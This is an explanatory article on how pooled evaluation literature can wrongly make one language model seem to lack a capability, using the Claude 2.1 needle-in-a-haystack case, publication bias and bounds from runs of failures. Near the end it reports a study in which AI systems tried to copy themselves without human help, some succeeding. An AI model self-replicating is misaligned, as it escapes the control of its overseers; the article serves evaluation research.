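# How comparing one AI model with pooled studies can wrongly suggest that it lacks a capability

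## What does it mean to say that one model lacks a capability others have?

Evaluators often judge a new large language model by comparing its score with published scores for other models or for people. If the new model fails where the others succeeded, it may still have the capability being tested, even when every score is correct, because the published studies may have used an easier question, more attempts, a better prompt or a more lenient grader. The new model is the *target model*, the published results are the *reference pool*, and the conclusion that the target lacks a capability the members of the pool have is a *claim of unique absence*.

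### Claude 2.1 and the hidden sentence

In November 2023, OpenAI's newest version of GPT-4 could take in 128,000 tokens of text at once (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Anthropic's new Claude 2.1 could take in 200,000, around 500 pages. Greg Kamradt (2023), in *Needle In A Haystack*, published a simple way to check whether the models could use all that text. He hid one sentence, the needle, in a long document and asked the model a question that the sentence answered. He repeated this with the sentence at different depths and the document at different lengths. He tested GPT-4 on 8 November and Claude 2.1 on 21 November. He used Paul Graham's essays about startups as the document. The needle was that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the question was "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?"

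GPT-4 and Claude both got worse as the documents grew. In his slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, Kamradt recorded that GPT-4 began to slip on long documents when the needle lay between 10% and 50% of the way down, and that Claude's accuracy fell progressively with length. He did not claim that only Claude had this weakness. The news site The Decoder noted in *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* that GPT-4 had done better in the same procedure, but treated the weakness as common to both. Dhinakaran and Jolley (2024), in *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, made the strongest comparison by calling GPT-4 the industry's current leader at this task, but they did not claim that Claude alone lacked the ability. A reader who saw only Claude's overall score of 27% might conclude that it did.

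Anthropic gave its own explanation in December, in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. Claude had often replied that the essay gave no definitive answer. Anthropic had trained the model to avoid unsupported statements, including answers based on documents with too little information. It believed that this training kept Claude from relying on a stray remark about sandwiches in the middle of essays about startups. The wording may also have contributed, because the needle named the "best" thing and the question asked for the "most fun", so a person reading literally could have given the same answer. When Anthropic's staff planted a "National Needle Hunting Day" in a spending bill, Claude identified the line but still did not confirm that the holiday existed. When they asked about a sentence that Graham himself had written, Claude answered correctly wherever the sentence appeared in the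 200,000 tokens, with no change to the prompt.

The remedy was to begin Claude's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". A language model continues the text it is given, and a sentence from the document naturally follows those words, so Claude supplies one without first assessing whether the document justifies an answer. According to Anthropic, this raised Claude's score on Kamradt's test from 27% to 98%.

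The 98% is the developer's figure for its own product, and Dhinakaran and Jolley, who work for a vendor of evaluation software, could not reproduce it. They used a random number as the needle, changed it on every trial and had a program search the reply for it. With the added instruction, Claude's misses fell by more than half, from 165 to 74, and the rest may have been real failures of retrieval. Anthropic also reports 90–95% accuracy on Graham's own sentence *with* the new prompt and calls that an improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a model that had already answered correctly at every position. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) later reported a broader test with 30 different needles and a second collection of documents. In that test, also the developer's own, Claude 2.1 averaged 94.5% with a similar sentence added, and 92.7% at the full 200,000 tokens.

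Dhinakaran and Jolley tried both prompts on Claude but only a simple one on GPT-4, so GPT-4 did not get the same help in their comparison. The Decoder wrote at the time, in *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs*, that tests would be needed to find out whether the sentence had any effect on GPT-4. On OpenAI's user forum, in the thread *Interesting Research Out of Anthropic on Long Context Prompting*, one user asked for that experiment, and another objected that OpenAI's chat format did not let developers begin the model's answer.

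*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a paper from NVIDIA, comes closest to an answer. It tested the same version of GPT-4 as Kamradt and ended each prompt with the opening words of an answer to prevent refusals and explanations. With this comparable help, GPT-4 found a plain needle in Graham's essays in all 500 trials at each length up to 128,000 tokens, and the weakness Kamradt had seen disappeared. But the needle was now a "magic number" and the question repeated its wording, which may account for some of the gain. The NVIDIA group also tested no Claude model, and none of these testers gave both models the same needle with and without the sentence.

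The plain needle test no longer separates leading models. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reports a score of 99.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a vendor's study of 18 models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, notes that such models score nearly perfectly on needle tests but finds that they become less reliable on other tasks as the input grows.

### What a model can do, did, and tends to do

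A *capability* is something a model can do under suitable conditions. *Observed performance* is what it did under the conditions of one test, and a *propensity* is what it tends to do when it has more than one option. Claude 2.1 could find the sentence, at least much of the time, but it tended not to rely on a sentence that looked out of place, and its observed performance was 27%.

From outside, a model that cannot find a sentence and a model that finds it and distrusts it may give the same reply. Users in the OpenAI forum thread saw the difficulty: one insisted that Anthropic was describing reluctance rather than poor retrieval, and another answered that nobody could tell the two apart without looking under the hood. One can do it by changing the conditions, however, and that is what Anthropic did. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle pictures as well as text,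 puts the idea formally. For a task *X* that depends on certain prerequisites,

$$Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 \mid do(A = a)),$$

where *X* = 1 means that the model succeeds and *do*(*A* = *a*) means that the experimenter has put the prerequisites into state *a*. The experimenter can supply nothing ("natural capability"), supply the correct prerequisites ("intrinsic capability") or supply false ones ("resilience capability"). Suppose that a model must say which of two objects in a picture is larger. If it fails unaided and succeeds once someone tells it where the objects are, the trouble lay in locating them. What the study calls natural capability is close to what observed performance means here. The method has an obvious limit, which is that an experimenter can only supply the prerequisites she has thought of, and few would have listed "is willing to quote an odd sentence" among the prerequisites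 of reading.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability differently, as a model's stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failed item is therefore "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since unstable output, ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer could have caused it. Claude's steady reluctance about out-of-place sentences is a weak capability under this definition, confined to one kind of item, but under the first definition it is a propensity that hides a capability. The disagreement is partly about words, but the purpose of a test can settle which definition to use. A customer whose documents are full of odd insertions cares what the model will do with them. An assessor who asks what a determined user could get out of a model needs to know what it can do, and this second sense is the one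 that matters when claiming that a model lacks a capability. Such a claim is incomplete without the conditions under which it holds, since adding one sentence was enough to overturn the claim about Claude.

### Three claims in one

Nobody quite claimed that Claude 2.1 cannot retrieve a sentence from a long document though other models can, but the example shows what such a claim requires. Claude must lack the capability, the other models must have it, and the testers must have measured Claude and the others by the same standard. Evidence for any one of these doesn't establish the other two.

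The usual evidence that a target lacks a capability is a *null result*, a test that found no sign of it. How strongly a null result supports that conclusion depends on the test's *sensitivity*, the probability that it detects a capability the model has. A needle test has low sensitivity for retrieval if it leads a cautious model to decline to answer. Sensitivity also depends on *elicitation*, which is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do, including the prompt, worked examples, tools, time to reason and further training. Adding a sentence to the prompt, as Anthropic did, is one of the simplest forms of elicitation.

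How strongly a failed trial counts against a model depends on the test's sensitivity, *s*, and its *false positive rate*, *f*, which is the probability that the test reports a capability the model does not have. After one failed trial, the odds that the model has the capability are the earlier odds multiplied by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). Suppose the odds start even, *f* is zero, and Anthropic's two scores are the sensitivities of the two prompts. One miss under the old prompt then multiplies the odds by 0.73 and leaves a 42% chance that the model can do the task. One miss under the new prompt multiplies them by 0.02 and leaves a 2% chance. Even under the old prompt, though, Claude 2.1 found the needle in about a quarter of the trials, which is already a reason to think that it could do the task.

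The claim also requires evidence that the other models have the capability, and a false positive can make them seem to have it when they don't. For example, a careless test would credit a model with retrieving an answer from a famous novel in its prompt when the model had learnt the answer in training. Hsieh and colleagues used invented needles partly to reduce this risk. The capability must also be described no more broadly than the evidence supports. In Hsieh and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored 100% on the plain needle at 128,000 tokens but averaged 84.8% over eight retrieval tasks, some of which added decoys or asked for several needles at once. These results strongly support the claim that GPT-4 can retrieve one plain sentence, but not the claim that it can retrieve whatever it needs from a long document.

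The claim that Claude lacks a capability other models have makes sense only if "capability" means the same thing for all of them, and only the tests define what it means. If two models are equally capable, we would expect one to fail a hard version of a test and the other to pass an easy version. Kamradt's tests differed in this way. He tested GPT-4 at 15 lengths up to 128,000 tokens and Claude at 35 lengths up to 200,000. Thirteen of those 35 were longer than GPT-4 could accept, so Claude's 27% is an average over a harder test.

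Tests can also have unnoticed differences in the *harness*, the software that presents tasks to a model, manages its context and tools, and reads its answers. In *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, the version of the needle test in the British government's Inspect Evals collection, the harness calls a model once to retrieve the needle and again to compare the reply with the correct answer, so a fault in the second call would look like a failure to retrieve the needle. *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K* reports that GPT-4 found single needles 100% of the time in documents of 60,000 to 120,000 tokens. It suggests that this may be because the test called GPT-4 directly, while others had used a software library called LangChain.

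Even scores in the same table may come from different procedures. *LoongRL* (2025) reports RULER scores for many models side by side. For ordinary models, it kept the phrase at the end of the prompt that steers a model into completing an answer. For models that reason at length before answering, it removed the phrase and allowed up to 8,192 tokens of output. This may have been the right choice, since the phrase could have cut the reasoning short. But anyone who copies the scores into a reference pool without the footnotes will treat them as if they came from the same procedure.

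### Where the mistake does harm

Safety decisions sometimes rest on such comparisons. In 2024, Anthropic's policy was to examine a new model's biological risks more closely if, among other triggers, it showed a 25% jump over Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of questions. If an evaluator elicited less of the new model's ability than of the old one's, the measured jump would be smaller and the evaluator could miss the trigger. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, its largest model at the time, did worse than Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design. It concluded that it might have elicited too little of Opus's ability, although the results taken at face value would mean that the newer model had lost an ability the older one had. Anthropic was already testing a version of Opus that refused less, so that unwillingness would not be mistaken for inability, and it had set its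 thresholds with a margin for imperfect elicitation.

Wrongly concluding that a model lacks a capability can lead researchers to explain something that did not happen. The Decoder attributed Claude's misses to "lost in the middle", the tendency of models to overlook information in the middle of a long input. Anthropic attributed them to training in caution. A researcher who accepts the first explanation will study how models attend to distant text, while one who accepts the second will study what they learnt about when to answer. The original 27% result is not enough to tell which explanation is right. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) later found that measured recall varies with the content of the prompt and can suffer when that content conflicts with a model's training data, which is a third possible explanation.

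A wrong conclusion about what a model can do directly affects people who are choosing one. Based on Kamradt's charts, The Decoder advised its readers to give models 8,000 to 16,000 tokens at a time, whatever the maximum. *GPT-4 vs Claude-2 context recall analysis*, by a developer who writes as zvone187, describes a different test from about the same time. He filled the context with random key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key, 30 times for each length and region of the text. Claude did very well up to 96,000 tokens, while GPT-4 did rather poorly at that length and beyond. Someone choosing between the two for long documents would have bought GPT-4 based on Kamradt's charts but Claude based on zvone187's results.

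## How can a pooled literature make equal models look different?

Kamradt and zvone187 each ran one study, and they ranked GPT-4 and Claude in opposite orders. Collecting more studies solves this problem if every model gets about the same number. But older and more popular models usually have many studies, while a new target model may have only one. This imbalance can make the target look like an exception even when all the models are equally capable and no individual study contains a mistake.

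### When one success is enough

Suppose that eleven models all have a capability, and that each study of a model has a 0.6 probability of detecting it. Ten of the models form the reference pool, and each has five independent published studies. The eleventh model is the target and has one study. A reviewer credits a model with the capability if at least one study found it. This rule seems reasonable, since a model that has done something once can presumably do it.

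The reviewer fails to credit a reference model only if all five of its studies missed the capability, so the chance of credit is

$$1 - 0.4^5 = 0.99.$$

The target's one study misses with probability 0.4. The chance that the reviewer credits all ten reference models but not the target is therefore

$$0.4 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.36.$$

More than a third of the time, the reviewer will see ten models that can do the task and one that apparently can't. If every model had one study, the chance would be 0.4 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.24%. The figure rises quickly with the first few extra studies:

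| Studies of each reference model | Chance that the reviewer credits all ten | Chance that the target alone seems to lack the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 17% | 7% |
| 3 | 52% | 21% |
| 5 | 90% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |

The last column can't go above 40%, which is the chance that the target's own study fails. If the target also had five studies, it would be the only model without credit 0.9% of the time.

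The ten successes add no evidence that the target lacks the capability, even though ten successes against one failure looks like strong evidence. If the target really lacked the capability and the studies never gave false positives, the reviewer would see this pattern 90% of the time with five studies for each reference model, compared with 36% if the target had it. With one study each, the figures would be 0.6% and 0.24%. The ratio is 2.5 in both cases because it depends only on the target's own failed study. If anything, the pool is a reason to think that the target can do the task. Someone who knows that ten similar models have a capability might start with odds of ten to one that the eleventh has it too, and one failed study of this kind would reduce those odds to four to one.

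The calculation assumes that the five studies of a model are independent. If all five used the same prompt, and success depended only on whether that prompt suited the model, they would succeed or fail together and count as one study. The 36% would then fall back to 0.24%. Most real pools are somewhere in between. Varied methods usually strengthen a literature, but here they make the rule more lenient, because each new method gives a reference model another chance to succeed.

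False positives accumulate in the same way. If a study wrongly reports the capability 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong report in five studies is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If ten models all lack the capability and each has five studies, the reviewer would wrongly credit two or three of them on average, and at least one 92% of the time. The reviewer is very unlikely to credit all ten, but one false credit is enough for someone to write that "other models have shown this ability".

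Pooling studies also makes credit less informative. A capable model is twelve times as likely as an incapable one to succeed in a single study (0.6 against 0.05), but only about four times as likely to succeed at least once in five (0.99 against 0.23). Requiring two successes in five would improve the evidence about the pool, since a reviewer would still credit 91% of capable models but only about 2% of incapable ones. But a target with one study could never meet that standard, so the stricter rule would make the comparison with the target even less fair.

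### When the reviewer averages the scores

Many reviewers average a model's published scores instead of looking for any success. This removes the main source of the error, because extra studies don't raise a model's expected average. But they do make the average less variable, while the target's score still comes from a single study. Suppose again that all eleven models are equal and that study results are normally distributed around the same true score. With one study each, the target comes last one time in eleven, or 9% of the time. If each reference model's score is an average of five studies, the target comes last about 25% of the time. It comes first just as often, but nobody would then claim that it lacks a capability.

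Averaging also can't remove a study effect, a shift in scores that comes from how a study was run and affects every model in it. Suppose that every model would score 80% on an easy version of a test and 40% on a hard one. If each reference model has four easy studies and one hard study, it averages 72%, while a target whose only study is hard scores 40%. The 32-point gap comes entirely from the mix of tests, and adding more studies to the pool in the same proportions would only make the gap look more certain.

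Even a real gap between the target and the pool's average doesn't show that the target differs from every member. The statistician Stephen Senn, in *Is Pooling Fooling?*, makes this point about a dispute over the painkiller rofecoxib. In 2004, Jüni and colleagues combined trials that had compared the drug with naproxen, with other anti-inflammatory drugs or with a placebo, and concluded that it carried a higher cardiovascular risk than placebo. Two scientists at Merck, the manufacturer, objected that one shouldn't pool different comparators at all. Senn thinks both sides were wrong. Pooling unlike comparisons is a legitimate way to test whether the drug differs from at least one comparator, but a positive result doesn't show that it differs from each one. Similarly, a target that scores below the average of ten models may match several of them, and the claim that only the target lacks a capability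 requires it to fall short of all ten.

Senn also defends using averages to make decisions. If patients did better on average with treatment B than with treatment A, and we know nothing else, doubts about whether B suits a particular patient are no reason to prescribe A. Someone who has to choose a model today could reasonably rely on average scores for the same reason. But they can judge that one model is likely to do better without believing that the other lacks a capability.

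### Half the results, nearly all the papers

Ecologists have measured how much the any-success rule can inflate a literature. In *The significance gap*, Žanko and Culina examined 26,547 results from 359 papers published in five journals between 2018 and 2020. They counted a result as significant if *p* was below 0.05, meaning that a result at least as extreme would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no effect. Only 49.7% of the results were significant, but 98.9% of the papers contained at least one significant result, so someone who judged by papers would think that ecologists almost always find something.

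Most of the difference is due to the length of the papers. The median paper had 30 results. If each result has a 49.7% chance of being significant and the results are independent, a paper with *n* of them contains at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.497)^n.$$

Averaged over the papers, this gives 99.0%, almost exactly what Žanko and Culina observed. So the papers' near-perfect record isn't, by itself, evidence that journals reject papers without a significant result. Žanko and Culina still suspect that journals do this, because researchers who need one significant result may keep running analyses until they get it, which would make their papers longer. Papers with fewer results did have a higher share of significant ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

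They then compared these journal papers with 17,879 studies from other researchers' meta-analyses, 464 in all, which statistically combine the results of many studies. Of the 104,418 results taken from these studies, 41.1% were significant, not far below the 49.7% in the journal papers. But only 63.6% of the studies had a significant result, compared with 98.9% of the journal papers. The meta-analysts had typically taken only two results from each study, so there were far fewer chances of finding a significant one.

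To compare the two collections fairly, Žanko and Culina took the same number of results from every study. They drew one result at random from each, recorded whether it was significant, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then did the same with 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 results per study. With one result each, 60% of the journal papers and 46% of the meta-analysis studies had a significant result, so the gap shrank from 35 points to 14. The 60% is higher than 49.7% because every paper now counts equally, and the papers with the most results had lower rates. With 20 results each, the figures were about 99% and 89%, although only 229 papers and 1,031 studies had enough results to be included.

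Some difference therefore remained after effort was equalised. It may reflect selective reporting, since results in the main text of the journal papers were significant more often than those in the supplements (60.1% against 48.5%). It may also arise because the journal papers mostly supplied regression coefficients and similar estimates, while the meta-analyses supplied standardised effect sizes.

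A reviewer can use the same procedure for language models, although a significant result in ecology isn't the same thing as a capability in a model. With models in place of papers, she would draw one study per model at random, note which models succeed, and repeat this many times. In the worked example above, that would reduce the chance of a false exception from 36% to 0.24%. The studies must be comparable in other respects, however, so she has to know how each one was done.

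### What the published evaluations contain

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how much a reader can learn from academic papers that test language models. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". They found 112,303 papers and kept 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. They focused mainly on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to extract the details from each paper's title and abstract, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers where it was available to them. To check the extraction, they coded papers from a sample of 450 by hand.

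The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points behind the strongest model publicly available at the time of the test. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about four points a year.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the researchers had run their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduced the median gap to 3.83 points, while assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52. Many papers also said only "ChatGPT", which the main analysis treated as GPT-3.5. Using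 each paper's date to interpret the name reduced the median gap to 9.01.

It is harder for a reviewer to tell whether two models had the same help. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often turn this on or off. Of the 524 full-text papers that tested such a model, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, reported whether the model had any. More papers (71.9%) described their prompting, but only 36 of 3,052 disclosed every setting that applied to their model. If a reference model passed with reasoning on and the target failed with it off, a reviewer could not tell from most of these papers.

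Abstracts can also mislead by drawing conclusions about models that the study didn't test. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, although the papers had tested only particular models. The figure is 50.2% or 58.6% depending on which of two coders' labels is used as the standard. They also estimate that the odds of an abstract generalising in this way rose by about 23% a year. If an abstract says that language models can interpret a certain kind of scan, but the study tested only GPT-4o, a reviewer who works from abstracts may credit the whole reference pool with the capability. A target model that fails would then look like an exception, even though nobody has tested whether language models in general can do the task.

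Gringras and Salahshoor's data didn't support their registered hypothesis that papers reporting failure had tested weaker models. Papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. A reviewer therefore can't dismiss published failures by saying that they mostly come from older models.

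As a remedy, they propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items:

- The first three ask for the exact version of the model, the provider and means of access, and the date of the tests.
- Items 4 to 6 ask why the researchers chose that model from its family, whether they mean to describe the best available AI or only a model of that tier, and what they compared it with.
- Items 7 to 11 cover elicitation: whether reasoning was on, how much of it the model could do, and which tools, surrounding software and prompts it had.
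- The last two ask for the sampling settings and number of runs, and for a conclusion that matches the evidence.

Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject papers without review if they omit the model version, the scope of the claim or the reasoning mode. Reporting all three would take about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification instead requires the version and the date, and they acknowledge that they haven't yet reconciled the two rules. The items on tools, prompts and number of runs matter just as much for comparing models across papers, but a paper could omit all of them and still pass either rule. The checklist also can't show how many other studies of the same model exist, and the any-success error depends on that number.

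Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge most of their audit's limits. It measures how far a tested model was from the frontier, and they stress that this isn't distance from the truth. They didn't rerun any study, so they can't say whether a stronger model or better elicitation would have reversed its conclusion. They also don't know why researchers chose the models they did, though cost, access and publication delays are possible reasons. They estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers on the two topics they checked. The two coders agreed too seldom on which model was a paper's main one. The audit's plan required Gringras and Salahshoor to stop and revalidate the procedure, but they instead replaced the coders' choice with a mechanical rule and continued. This probably doesn't threaten the main finding, because they report that the median gap stays between 10.45 and 14.01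 points whichever of a paper's listed models they use.

Gringras and Salahshoor's audit shows that the literature often omits the information a reviewer would need to avoid falsely claiming that one model alone lacks a capability. They didn't look for such claims, so their audit doesn't show how often reviewers have made false ones.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found a similar pattern in medicine with a simpler measure. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and measured how long before each study's publication the newest model it named had been released. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026. Some increase was inevitable because a discontinued model gets older every month. Researchers moved to newer models, but this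 offset only about 56% of this aging.

Studies with stronger designs didn't identify their models better. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% had tested a family that its developer no longer updated. Only half identified the system precisely, compared with 83% of studies that simply compared models. A reviewer who gives trials the most weight, as medical reviewers usually do, will therefore skew the reference pool towards outdated and vaguely identified models. A current target model may then be compared with a 2023 trial of "ChatGPT" that shares only the task.

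### What happens when someone assembles the scores

Several groups that tried to gather published scores into one dataset found that much of the information they needed was missing. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, extracted 18,127 scores for four models from 1,737 papers of 2023 and 2024. Half of the records lacked the number of worked examples in the prompt, and 30% lacked the name of the prompting method. They checked 40 records by hand and concluded that these gaps generally came from the original papers, not from the extraction. They suggest that a missing value probably means the default set-up, but a reader can't confirm that.

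Within two years, the number of records per model had also become very unequal. GPT-4 had 12,475, GPT-4o 4,589, Claude 3 Opus 661 and Gemini 1.0 Pro 402. GPT-4 therefore had 31 times as many chances as Gemini 1.0 Pro to score a success. The difference in *independent* chances was smaller, since a typical paper contributed about ten records with much the same method. Even so, someone who credited a model with any skill it had ever shown would have had a far longer list for GPT-4. Park and colleagues avoided this problem in their analysis of prompting by comparing only scores from the same table of the same paper, for the same model and dataset.

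Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined a larger set of results in *Evaluation Cards*, about 102,000 for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They looked for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the prompt template and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the entries. Some of these gaps may have arisen when contributors compiled the data, but developers' own reports were less complete than outside testers' reports. Where both had reported on the same thing, outside testers had filled in 16.6% of the fields and developers had filled in none.

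They also found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. This limits how far the worked example applies, because most models don't have five independent studies on any single benchmark, so the any-success rule has few results to pool. The danger is greater when a reviewer defines the capability broadly, such as "legal reasoning" or "planning", and counts success on any of a dozen benchmarks. And if only one party has tested a model on a benchmark, nobody can tell how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the tester. Where several organisations had reported scores for the same thing, their results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

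*Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes a recipe for training open models, lists two scores for GPT-OSS-120B on the Multi-challenge benchmark, 58.29 from a report by NVIDIA and 45.34 from the benchmark owner's leaderboard. If a reviewer took one model's score from NVIDIA and another's from the leaderboard, two identical models could appear to be 13 points apart. Other scores in the paper agree much better. For example, Qwen3.5-122B's scores on a mathematics test range only from 89.48 to 92.92 across three sources. Because the gap between sources varies, a reviewer can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

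Developers often mix sources in this way when they introduce a new model. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Developers had copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports in 22 of them, and had rerun the competitors under one set-up in only eight. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, because a developer may be unable to run a rival's model. Readers can allow for copied scores if the report marks them, but otherwise they can't tell whether a difference comes from the models or from the tests.

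Benchmark papers can leave out how they combine several attempts into one score, the rule that matters most here. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot audit, gave only two of the twelve full marks for their inference settings. Those two, WebArena and AgentBench, state both this rule and how they sampled a model's answers. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model passed on its only attempt or on the best of many. Counting the best of many applies the any-success rule within a single study.

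Reporting has improved in some respects. *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier review by Balloccu and colleagues of 212 papers, of which only 29.3% gave the model's version and 79.3% made unfair comparisons between models. In medicine, Bin Tareaf and colleagues report that the share of studies identifying the system they tested rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026, although they accepted a date of access or a sampling setting in place of the version. In 2023, a version number was nearly enough to identify what someone had tested, but models have since gained new settings, so readers now also need to know about reasoning and tools.

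### The studies nobody published

So far the pool has contained every study that researchers carried out. If they publish successes more readily than failures, the published record will also exaggerate how sensitive the tests are. Return to the worked example, in which a study detects the capability 60% of the time, and suppose that every success appears in print but only one failure in five does. The share of successes among published studies of capable models is then

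$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.88.$$

After the target's single failure, a reviewer who mistakes this 88% for the test's sensitivity will multiply the odds that the target has the capability by 0.12, when the correct factor is 0.4. Starting from even odds, she will conclude that the target has an 11% chance of having the capability, when the correct figure is 29%. The same filter also raises the share of false positives among published studies. If 5% of all studies of incapable models wrongly report success, about 21% of the published ones will be false positives.

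Other sciences have good evidence of such a filter. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) summarises some of it, including Fanelli's finding that positive results became more common across disciplines and work by Franco and colleagues on unpublished null results. The evidence for language models is thinner. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) applied two standard checks to studies of how well models persuade people. Egger's test, which looks for a tendency of small studies to report unusual effects, found one (*p* = 0.018). Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the distribution, found none missing. The researchers judged the risk of publication bias to be low and attributed the Egger's result to the small number of studies and the large differences between them. For the same reasons, the trim-and-fill result is only weak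 evidence that no studies are missing.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of how design choices affect language model performance, notes that developers are more likely to release a model that does well. The study corrected for one form of bias, in which the noisiest estimates look the largest and attract the most attention. It compared the size of each estimated effect with its standard error and calculated what effect would remain if the error were zero. The corrected effects of popular design features were small, at most about three percentage points of accuracy. But this correction works only on reported results, and the study acknowledges that it can't comment on designs that nobody trained or published.

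None of this work measures how often researchers leave unpublished a test in which a model failed to show a capability. For some AI models, publication could even favor failures, since a paper showing that a famous model fails at something easy will attract readers. A famous target's failure might then be published while similar failures by less interesting models are not, making the target appear to be the only model that failed.

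## How many trials does a finding of absence need?

Suppose that the target model has its own study, all the results were reported, and the model failed every attempt. A short test can still easily miss a capability, because a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

### What a run of failures rules out

If the model succeeds at each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it fails all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, we reject any value of *p* that makes such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

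$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 20 failures the bound is 13.9%. When *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. This shortcut is called the "rule of three", which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Rule of three |
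|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Ruling out a 10% success rate therefore takes 29 attempts, and ruling out 1% takes 299. A model with a 13.9% success rate, the highest rate not ruled out after the first 20 failures, is far from incapable. It would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 20 attempts.

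The upper bound on a model's success rate stays above zero however many times the model fails. The lower bound stays at zero until the first success, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out about sampling a model for harmful answers. A test can show that a success rate is low, but someone still has to decide how low a rate counts as absence.

Evaluators often get a much more confident answer from the wrong formula. The usual standard error of a success rate is

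$$\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/N},$$

where θ̂ is the observed rate and *N* the number of questions. If the model fails every question, this is zero, as if 20 failures had settled the matter completely. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations in which they knew the true success rate. Intervals based on this formula were too narrow even with 100 questions, where the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which a standard statistics library can compute, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely.

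For 0 successes in 20, both of these give an upper limit of 16.1%. The exact method behind the table gives 16.8% for a two-sided interval, the default in most software, because that interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The sound methods barely differ, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the usual formula.

A large benchmark can contain very small samples. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which had fewer than three problems. A model that fails both problems in a category of two could still have a success rate of 78% on problems of that kind.

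Some recent safety papers do report bounds. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false alarms among 20 components where its evaluator should have found nothing. It reported a false-alarm rate of at most 13.91%, within the 20% tolerance it had set beforehand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the same arithmetic to models that give no harmful answers in a test. A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand prompts would give no harmful answers to the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark 73.1% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set the paper reviewed had 2,100.

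### Ten attempts at self-replication

The bound matters most when a table sorts models into those with and without a dangerous capability. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) gave each of 32 AI systems, all built on different language models, ten chances to copy itself without human help. Eleven succeeded at least once (the paper elsewhere says nine), and the other 21 never did. The models are old now, but the design shows how much ten attempts can establish.

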